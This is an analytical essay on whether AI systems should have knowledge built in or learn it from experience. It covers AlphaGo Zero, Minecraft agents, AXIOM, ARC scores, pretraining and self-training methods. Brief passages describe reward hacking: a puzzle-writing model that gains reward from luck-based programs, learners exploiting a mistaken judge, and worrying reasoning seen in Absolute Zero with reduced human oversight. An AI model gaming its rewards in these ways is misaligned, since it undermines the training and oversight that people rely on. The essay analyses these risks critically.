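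The history is persuasive for games and speech, where researchers could generate or collect enormous amounts of data. But cheaper computation doesn't make physical experience easier to collect. A robot that needs a million attempts to learn to pour tea will break about as many cups ten years from now as it would today, unless a simulator can replace most of the attempts.

### What Brooks and Marcus say in reply

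A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that people still contribute their knowledge, but in different places. They design the network's architecture and training procedure, and they collect and label the images. In his view, collecting and labeling images builds in knowledge just as much as programming a rule would.

Brooks's main example is convolutional networks, which people design to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. He expected the computation to grow by many orders of magnitude if the network had to learn this too. Sutton concedes part of the point in his essay, where he lists convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" among the things modern vision still uses. Later evidence favours Sutton on the rest, since the vision transformers that matched newborn chicks did not have this invariance built in.

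Brooks also mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they see the same red in different lighting, an ability called colour constancy. He thinks building this ability into a network would be no more of a cheat than collecting enough labelled pictures to teach it. Finally, he asks for the total cost of each method, including power. In 2019 a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for its computing, compared with 20 for a human brain.

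The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made a similar argument in 2018 about DeepMind's game-playing programs. Their designers had given them tree search, convolution and the rules of the game, even though the programs were said to have learned without human knowledge. Marcus wanted AI to start with more of this kind of machinery, including representations of objects, operations on variables, and some notion of cause.

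Brooks and Marcus are right that no successful system started blank. Sutton's position is consistent with this, because he favours building in search and learning methods. His only objection is to building in what those methods are meant to discover. The disagreement is about what falls between the two, such as objects and symmetries. Experiments that remove one kind of knowledge at a time would settle it better than arguments from history.

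### Go with and without human games

The first version of AlphaGo learned from about 160,000 games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017, started from random play and used no human games.

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. Given a position, the network returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. To choose a move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times. In each simulation it follows the moves with the highest value of

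Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of trying the move so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The search therefore begins with moves the network rates highly and shifts towards those that turn out well. Afterwards, the program trains the network to predict both the search's choice of moves and the winner of the game. The program bootstraps itself because a better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

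AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days. The table uses Elo ratings, in which a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average.

| Player | Human games | Hand-designed features | Elo rating |
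|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the most useful comparison because it used the same kind of network and search as AlphaGo Zero. Zero beat it 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of Zero's design to imitate human experts. This network played better than the self-taught one at first but fell behind within a day. It remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, which suggests that Zero had found a different way to play.

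Neither comparison isolates the effect of starting from human games, since Master also had hand-designed features and the imitator was never trained by playing against itself. Together they show that human games weren't needed and probably made the earlier programs slightly weaker.

The last row of the table supports Marcus's view. Removing the search lowers the program's rating by 2,130 points, so the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The search relied on a perfect simulator, which was possible because the designers had supplied the rules. The designers also got eight training examples from every position, because rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. The rules and these symmetries are excellent things to build in because they are exactly true and will never change.

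A later DeepMind program, MuZero, did not need a built-in simulator to look ahead. It learned its own model of the game and matched AlphaZero, which had been given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It still had to play millions of games, and the environment still provided the legal moves in the current position and the final result.

### StarCraft and Minecraft

Random play in Go always ends with a winner, so even a beginner gets useful feedback. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and has to build an economy and an army over thousands of steps. A program that acts at random is unlikely ever to produce a sensible strategy.

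DeepMind's AlphaStar, from 2019, first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then penalized it for moving too far from their style and gave it extra reward for constructing buildings in the order a human player had used. The finished program ranked above 99.8% of active players.

DeepMind then tested smaller versions of the program, each with a component missing. The agent with all three uses of human data had a rating of 1,540. The agent with none had a rating of 149, which means it should win about one game in 3,000 against the other. This is the clearest result in favour of human data in any of these games. However, each agent was allowed only 10 billion steps, so the test shows that human data greatly reduces the exploration needed, but not that StarCraft is impossible to learn without it.

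OpenAI Five casts doubt on the stronger conclusion. In the same year, it beat the world champions at Dota 2, another complex team game, after learning entirely from self-play, with the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. But its designers also built in some of their knowledge of the game by rewarding useful steps, such as killing enemies, and by writing scripts to buy most of its equipment.

Two projects took opposite approaches to Minecraft, where getting a diamond requires making a long sequence of tools. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), from 2022, learned from human play. Paid players recorded about 2,000 hours of games along with their key presses and mouse movements. A network trained on these recordings learned to infer players' actions from video, then labelled 70,000 hours of online videos with actions. A second network learned to imitate the players in those videos, and reinforcement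 learning improved it further.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2023, learns from scratch. It learns a world model from its own experience and trains on sequences of events that the model predicts.

| | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | 70,000 hours of video, plus 2,000 hours with recorded actions | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard, including dragging items in menus | A short list of actions, with one action to craft each item |
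| Reward | For items on the way to a diamond pickaxe | For each of 12 items up to a diamond |
| Changes to the game | None comparable | Blocks break faster |
| Main training | 720 GPUs for 9 days | One GPU for about 9 days |
| Result | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games | Every run found diamonds within 100 million steps |

DreamerV3's result is remarkable, but the table doesn't show that human video is useless, because VPT had much harder controls and went one step further by crafting a diamond pickaxe. OpenAI ran the fairest test of the video by training an agent with the same controls and reinforcement learning, but starting from a random network. That agent earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. DreamerV3 avoided this problem partly by using a better algorithm and partly by simplifying the actions, which also builds in knowledge about Minecraft.

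At 20 steps a second, 100 million steps take about 58 days. Running a game for that long is fine, but few people would let a robot move erratically around a workshop for two months.

### AXIOM's built-in objects

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent with no neural network that learns simple video games in 10,000 steps. Its designers built in these assumptions:

- A picture consists of objects, each with a position, a colour and a size.
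- Objects of the same type behave in the same way.
- An object moves according to one of several simple rules, each of the form *next state = D × current state + b*. Falling might be one rule and sliding another.
- Which rule applies depends on a few things, such as the player's action and the nearest other object.

The agent has to learn which objects a game contains, the rules for their motion, when each rule applies and what brings reward. It adds a rule when it observes something, such as a ball bouncing, and no existing rule gives it a probability of at least α × p₀. Here p₀ is the observation's probability under a blank rule, and α controls how readily the model grows. The agent uses the same test to add objects, types and conditions. Every 500 frames, it tries merging some of the conditions. If the ball has hit the floor in several places and brought a penalty each time, the agent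 can merge these cases and expect a penalty anywhere along the floor.

It chooses actions by simulating possible futures and selecting for high expected reward. It also selects for actions that would reveal more about the game, which is a form of intrinsic motivation.

The baselines were DreamerV3 and BBF, an agent known for learning quickly without a world model. The table gives the total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

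| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, distance tuned by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −76 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 234 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 192 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −38 |

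The ordinary version of AXIOM had the highest average in six games, though its lead in Impact was well within the variation between runs. It tied for first in two others and came last in Cross and Drive, so the paper overstates its results in saying it was at least on par in every game. Removing the reward for information raised its score in Cross from −68 to −7, apparently because the agent stopped seeking out places that were informative but lost it points.

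For the results in the last column, the designers built in a little more knowledge by specifying how close two objects must be to affect each other. With this addition, AXIOM beat both baselines in all ten games. But the designers had to choose the distance separately for each game, which is work that a general learner should save them.

AXIOM also has far fewer parameters, at most 1.6 million compared with DreamerV3's 420 million, and people can read what it has learned. For example, a map of its predictions in one game shows an area of punishment at the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball. When the experimenters changed the objects' shapes halfway through, AXIOM was almost unaffected. Changing the colours affected it more, because it classified the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn their behaviour.

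This is good evidence that the right assumptions reduce the experience an agent needs, but the test was very favourable to this agent. The same team designed both the agent and the games, whose plain, single-coloured objects move smoothly and rarely interact, which matches the agent's built-in assumptions. The baselines also improved when given more than 10,000 steps. The paper acknowledges that people engineered the priors, and leaves Atari and Minecraft for later work.

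### AlexNot and the ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to make priors easier to compare. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule is different in every puzzle but uses only ideas close to what people are supposedly born with, such as objects, counting and movement. A later series, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

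In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) wanted to see how far a program could get without neural networks. Their system, AlexNot, searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Like DreamCoder, it prefers the program that compresses the examples best. It finds candidates by evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge.

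AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second set. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger call this on par with the top three entries in the 2025 contest. The third-placed team scored 12.64%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but on private puzzles, so the comparison is only rough. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with the neural system that won the contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

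Building in core knowledge does not guarantee that a system will do well on new puzzles. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a solver that uses a language designed for describing objects. It solved 13.5% of the training puzzles in the easier ARC-AGI-1 but only 3.5% of the evaluation puzzles. The evaluation puzzles are harder, but the language may also be better suited to the puzzles its designers had seen. Chollet warned about this problem when he distinguished what is new to a system from what is new to its developer.

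Learning from scratch has done better on the same benchmark. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half, without hand-written detectors. Pretrained models score far higher than both approaches.

| System | Starting point | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Hand-written detectors and search | – | 13.33% | – |
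| Vakde's transformer | From scratch | 44% | 7% | – |
| A model with 76 million parameters | From scratch | – | 35.69% | – |
| Frieder's contest entries | A pretrained open model | – | 87.22% | 75.56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Pretrained | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The rows use different sets of puzzles, so only the large gaps between them are meaningful. The third row comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The fourth row comes from *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), and the last from ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, is now developing a fourth series about inventing new ideas.

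These scores are not enough to rank the systems by Chollet's measure. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes, which is a good estimate of its experience in that game. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize found that the model used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. But a pretrained network brings an enormous amount of prior knowledge (P) to every game, and the benchmark has no way to adjust for it.

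### Knowledge in the software around a model

The 2026 results also bear on Brooks's argument. To play ARC-AGI-3, a language model needs a harness, the software that passes it observations and manages its notes. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that requires the model to decide what the objects are, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games in July, compared with 13.33% without it. Some of the gain comes from replaying low-scoring games and keeping the better score, but most must come from the procedure that people wrote.

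Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a different set of games with ARC Prize's plain harness, which provides no such procedure. It made up its own compact notation for objects and rules. When a different harness let it run code, it also wrote maze solvers and tools for checking predictions. This looks like Sutton's pattern occurring within months, with a hand-designed method helping greatly until a stronger general system did much of the same work itself.

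The harness's design still affected scores. Astra's score at the same setting rose to 98.6% when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with such a harness and 70.3% with the plain one.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) regards the notation as vindicating his long campaign for symbolic world models. It supports his view that such models are useful, but it also suggests that developers don't have to build them in, because nobody gave Astra this notation. As Marcus says, we don't yet know how robust the ability is.

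### When to build knowledge in

Built-in knowledge helps most when a learner has little experience, as AXIOM does in its 10,000 steps, and helps less as experience accumulates. In BabyZWM, likewise, the choice of training objective mattered much less for networks with plenty of varied video.

The price of a mistake matters as well. Let D be the cost of writing the knowledge, n the number of trials it saves, and c the average cost of a trial, including damage. Building it in pays if

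D < n × c

Suppose the rule about stopping near walls takes an engineer a day to write, at a cost of $500, and prevents 1,000 collisions. If each collision would cause $2 of damage, the rule prevents $2,000 of damage. In a simulator, collisions cost almost nothing, so letting the robot learn by crashing would be cheaper. If one of the 1,000 collisions might injure somebody, the engineer should build in the rule rather than let the robot learn it from experience.

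The calculation also depends on whether the world changes. The rules of Go, once built in, have been useful in every game since 2017. A hand-drawn map of the workshop may be out of date in a week, and D then recurs every week. It makes more sense to give the robot a way of making maps, as evolution did for rat pups.

Designers can rarely be sure which of their assumptions will last, so it also matters whether the robot can revise them. Suppose they give odds of 999 to 1 that red boxes are too heavy to push, but the boxes are actually light. If the result of each push is twice as likely with light boxes as with heavy ones, ten pushes multiply the odds that the boxes are light by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The robot will then slightly favour the truth. But if the designers wrote the assumption as a fixed rule, with a probability of exactly 1, no number of pushes would change it, and the rule might also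 stop the robot from ever trying to push a red box.

A revisable assumption therefore gives the robot most of the early benefit and causes only a small, limited loss if it is false. AERA treats its learned models as revisable and retires those that keep failing. Designers could enter their own guesses in the same form. Fixed rules are better kept for facts that are certain, like the symmetry of a Go board, or for preventing errors that the robot must not make even once.

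## Starting from a model trained on human data

The systems with the highest ARC scores got most of their prior knowledge from text that people had written for other purposes. Engineers pretrain a network on such text, then train it further on tasks by rewarding success. This method has produced the strongest general systems so far.

The size of a seed that includes a pretrained network depends on whether one counts the parameters or only the code. The code to define and train a simple language model fits in a few hundred lines, close to Sutton's five pages. The parameters are much larger. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model stores about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion word pieces it trained on. That is roughly 10¹² bits in total, more than a hundred times the capacity of the human genome and nearly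 ten million times that of five pages of code.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's network also had far more parameters than its designers could have written by hand, but a short program generated all its early training data. A language model's training text comes from outside the program, so nobody could recreate the model's parameters from the code alone. In this sense, the people who wrote that text unintentionally wrote most of the seed.

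Such a seed easily meets Thórisson's condition that a new phenomenon must share some feature with what the learner already knows. If our workshop robot had a language model, it would know about ramps, gas alarms and charging plates before it moved, but it wouldn't know which floor tile the plate is on.

### Sutton and Karpathy on where to start

Sutton thinks imitating people is the wrong foundation. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argues that a prior has to be a belief that can turn out true or false. A robot that expects a box to slide can test this by pushing it, and an agent with a reward can find out whether an action was good. But a model that imitates text learns only what a person wrote next, and ordinary conversation doesn't show whether that was the right thing to say. Sutton concludes that the model has no goal and no "ground truth", and therefore no real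 prior knowledge.

Patel asked why engineers couldn't start with a language model and then train it on experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but he expects the bitter lesson to apply, because researchers who start with human knowledge get locked into it. He expects engineers to copy an agent that has learned about the world and let each copy continue from there, so he doesn't object to a large seed in itself. He considers this copying much more important than learning from people.

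Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, replied a few days later in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025). He points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning agent would. Evolution has given its brain a good starting state. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a model on data from the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Pretraining sets the model's billions of parameters to values from which reinforcement learning can begin.

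In the interview with Patel, Karpathy recalls an early OpenAI project that lacked this step. Its agents tried to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but random typing and clicking earned rewards so rarely that the agents had almost nothing to learn from. Engineers now build such agents on top of language models.

Patel objected that evolution mostly passes on a way of learning, because the genome is too small to hold the brain's wiring, while pretraining passes on an enormous number of facts. Karpathy accepted much of this. He thinks pretraining fills the network with knowledge and, separately, builds circuits that let the network learn from the text it is given. The knowledge may even be a handicap, because models rely on it too much. He would like to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core", which would be a much smaller seed.

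Karpathy has the better argument about how to begin, which is with a model trained on human data. VPT reports that in Minecraft, an agent that started from a random network earned almost no reward. Sutton is right that imitation supplies no goal, but the practice stage can supply one, and he told Patel that a model searching for a proof does have a goal. Sutton and Karpathy still disagree about whether starting from human text limits what an agent can eventually learn. Karpathy admits that people shape today's models at every stage, and he holds his own view with "double digit percent uncertainty".

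### Absolute Zero

People usually supply the tasks for the practice stage. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a pretrained model writes its own short programming puzzles and learns to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks the results.

1. The model reads a few earlier puzzles and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input. The only example that people provided was a program that returns its input unchanged.
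2. Python runs the program to get the output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The model tries to work out one part of the puzzle from the others. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a description and several examples.
4. Python checks the answer. When the model has written a program, Python also tries it on examples that the model has not seen, so a program that merely lists the known answers will fail.
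5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model for both jobs, writing puzzles and solving them.

If s is the share of attempts at a puzzle that succeed, the reward for writing it is

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

If the model attempts each puzzle eight times, a puzzle it solves twice gets a reward of 0.75, one it solves six times gets 0.25, and one it always or never solves gets 0. When solving, the model gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 for a badly formatted one.

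DiCode's score for a practice level is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, whereas this reward favours puzzles that the model can barely solve. Like DiCode's score, it can be inflated by luck. Running each program twice catches most random programs, but not one that scrambles a number thousands of times and returns the last digit. The model can't follow the calculation, but it will guess the digit correctly about once in ten tries, so it can receive close to the maximum reward for a puzzle that teaches it nothing.

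Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which they had used in training. The last column shows the average of the coding and mathematics gains.

| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |
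| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter version, which wrote all its own exercises, averaged 50.4 across the two subjects. The best comparable model, which had practised on 57,000 mathematics problems collected by people, averaged 48.6. This result is impressive, but the lead comes from doing fairly well at both subjects. In mathematics alone, several models that had practised on human problems scored higher, with the best at 45.8.

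The "zero" in the name refers only to the practice stage. The result depends heavily on the pretrained model, since the same procedure gained 3.2 points with one and 13.2 with another. The starting score doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two larger Qwen models began within 0.1 points of each other. A randomly initialized network would almost never write a program that runs, so it would get the same penalty almost every time and have little to learn from.

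The large gains in mathematics also suggest that the base model matters. Practice on Python puzzles can improve careful step-by-step reasoning, but it seems unlikely to teach a model much geometry. The model probably learned to make better use of mathematics it had already read. Zhao and colleagues report that the version built on Llama sometimes wrote worrying things in its reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment", and they want future work to include safety training. When a model sets its own exercises, people have fewer chances to notice how training is changing it.

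### Learning while the parameters stay frozen

An agent built on a language model can also learn without changing the model, by saving what it learns. Voyager, a 2023 agent that explored Minecraft, used a language model to suggest what to try next and to write programs for doing it. It saved the successful programs in a library and combined them into more complex ones, much as DreamCoder built new functions out of old ones.

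In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tried this without giving the agent a task. They put Claude Opus 4.7, running as a coding assistant, in control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The first message was "Begin", and the software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour, the island reset and the model lost its working memory but kept its text files. Each of 13 separate agents ran for 30 hours.

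The seed did contain a drive, in the form of a file describing the agent as curious and easily bored. A few sentences of English could do what Oudeyer and colleagues had done with a formula for learning progress, because the model had already learned how a curious person behaves. The agents built towers, spelled their names in cubes and went bowling with the rock. They also ran experiments, and nearly all of them discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, a rule the designers had hidden for them to find.

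Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 new agents that had the same model but empty files.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build many towers of five cubes | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Carry objects to the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
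| Throw a cube onto the highest point without climbing | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

Since the parameters were identical, the files must account for the difference. To test this more directly, the researchers erased single items from them. When they removed every mention of making cubes with the rock from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, the most that twelve cubes allow at five per tower. Its scores on the other goals stayed the same. At least six agents had worked out that a throw goes much higher in the middle of a jump, which the designers didn't know the simulator allowed. One agent took one minute to land a cube on the highest point with its notes on this trick, and 19 minutes without them.

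The files also had gaps and preserved mistakes. One agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and never stood on one in 30 hours or in the tests. Another had written that placing cubes by hand was unreliable and that it should build towers by throwing them. This was false, and its towers got taller when the researchers deleted the note. The agents themselves rarely deleted anything they had written. AERA would have kept checking such a belief and dropped it after enough failures, so a record of how often each note has proved right might help these agents too.

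This is strong evidence that a system can learn useful things with frozen parameters, but weaker evidence for the value of play, because Cloos and colleagues didn't compare it with 30 hours of another activity, such as practising with the objects under instruction. The agents received the name, position and shape of every object as text, and they already knew about towers, gravity and bowling, so they mostly had to learn how this particular island worked.

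### Studying before the tasks are known

A similar method helps with office work. In *Studying Without a Syllabus*, Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues (2026) let one model explore a set of files and tools, without knowing what anyone would ask about them, and leave behind notes, indexes or programs. A second model, with frozen parameters, then used these aids to do the tasks. The researchers compared two fixed study methods with an agent that chose its own. One fixed method practises on invented tasks and records the lessons, and the other sorts documents into a hierarchy of topics. In a further version, the agent could use ready-made programs for both fixed methods. Task scores run from 0 to 1.

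| Type of task | No study | Invented practice | Sorted documents | Agent's choice | Agent's choice, with ready-made methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching 100,195 documents | 0.197 | 0.285 | 0.471 | 0.247 | 0.286 |
| Questions about 697 office files | 0.549 | 0.609 | 0.535 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Work for a fictional law firm | 0.260 | 0.299 | 0.227 | 0.361 | 0.366 |
| Data analysis | 0.353 | 0.464 | 0.324 | 0.400 | 0.529 |
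| Banking, law and consulting | 0.183 | 0.231 | 0.221 | 0.224 | 0.233 |
| Everyday apps | 0.576 | 0.645 | 0.603 | 0.688 | 0.665 |

Study helped in 21 of the 24 comparisons. Without it, the second model needed two to eight attempts, with somebody picking the best, to match one attempt with good notes. Samuel and colleagues also tried raising the study budget from $1 to $50 on three sets of tasks, but results improved steadily on only one. The notes could also mislead the second model. In one case, it followed them to general pricing documents instead of the two files that contained the numbers it needed.

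Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the studying and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 did the tasks, so some of the benefit may have come from Opus's general ability, passed on through the notes along with facts about the files. Having Haiku do the studying too would separate the two effects.

Other evidence on notes written by models is less favourable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a test of written "skills", instructions that an agent can load when needed. Skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. The island agents and the studying agents had explored the environment their notes described, which may explain why they did better.

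Sutton complains in the Sequoia Capital interview that a language model's "weights never change" after training. The island agents still changed what they did after a surprise, and remembered it the next day, so frozen weights limit learning from experience but don't rule it out. A file can hold facts, procedures and programs, but a robot would struggle to write down exactly how it balances on a slope. The model also has to find and reread the right note each time, and its skill at using notes never improves.

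### Where self-training works

Absolute Zero relies on Python to tell right answers from wrong ones. Chen, Wang and Qu find that the quality of this check largely determines how far a system can improve itself. They rank the available checks from most to least reliable:

| Check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks every step of a proof | Few tasks can be stated this precisely |
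| Running the result | Testing a program on examples | A wrong program can pass the tests |
| Learned judge | Another model grades an essay | The judge makes mistakes, which the learner can exploit |
| The model's own confidence | Rewarding the answer it gives most often | It rewards confident errors |

They describe this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. The reason is easy to see at the bottom of the table. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, giving 12 eight times and 15 twice, and the right answer is 15. If the model rewards its most common answer, training will make 12 even more likely. Checking the answers with Python would reward the two correct attempts instead, making 15 more likely.

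In one experiment the survey describes, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work ten times without any outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, so the models were mostly rewording what they had. One checking step in the third round was enough to restart their progress. Training repeatedly on a model's own output can do lasting damage, because rare kinds of example disappear first and the model then has less variety to learn from. Mixing in real data helps, but nobody knows how much is enough.

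A good check doesn't guarantee steady progress either. In another study from the survey, the performance of models trained to write code improved and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although their reward came from a reliable test. Systems that invent their own tasks can also settle on a narrow range of tasks that earn high rewards. And a system may keep improving at a question that is no longer worth answering, which none of these checks would detect. Chen, Wang and Qu therefore still see a role for people in choosing what to work on.

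### Whether human data sets a ceiling

Sutton expects models built on human text to reach the limits of that text. He told Sequoia Capital that the internet is finite and the world is "massively bigger" than everything stored on it. In 2026, such models produced mathematics that people didn't already know, so his claim would be wrong if it ruled that out.

By July, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when certain algebraic formulas can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast program can approximate the best solution to many practical problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana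 Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. Neither result was in any text the models had been given.

They fit the survey's ranking, since a program can check a proof. They also fit what Sutton told Patel in 2025, that mathematics is "more like standard planning" because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". With enough computation, a model can reach a theorem that follows from axioms it already has, but it can't work out the position of the charging plate by reasoning alone.

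We also don't know how much starting from human text limits what a model can learn. AlphaGo started from human games and still beat top human players, but AlphaGo Zero became much stronger without them. We can't yet make the same comparison in mathematics, because no system that learned the subject from scratch appears to have reached research level.

Outside mathematics and programming, practice is much slower. Python can check thousands of short programs in the time it takes a robot to push one box. A robot with a pretrained model could start with sensible guesses about which boxes slide, test them, and record what happened. But cameras and motors give noisy results, and some mistakes break things.
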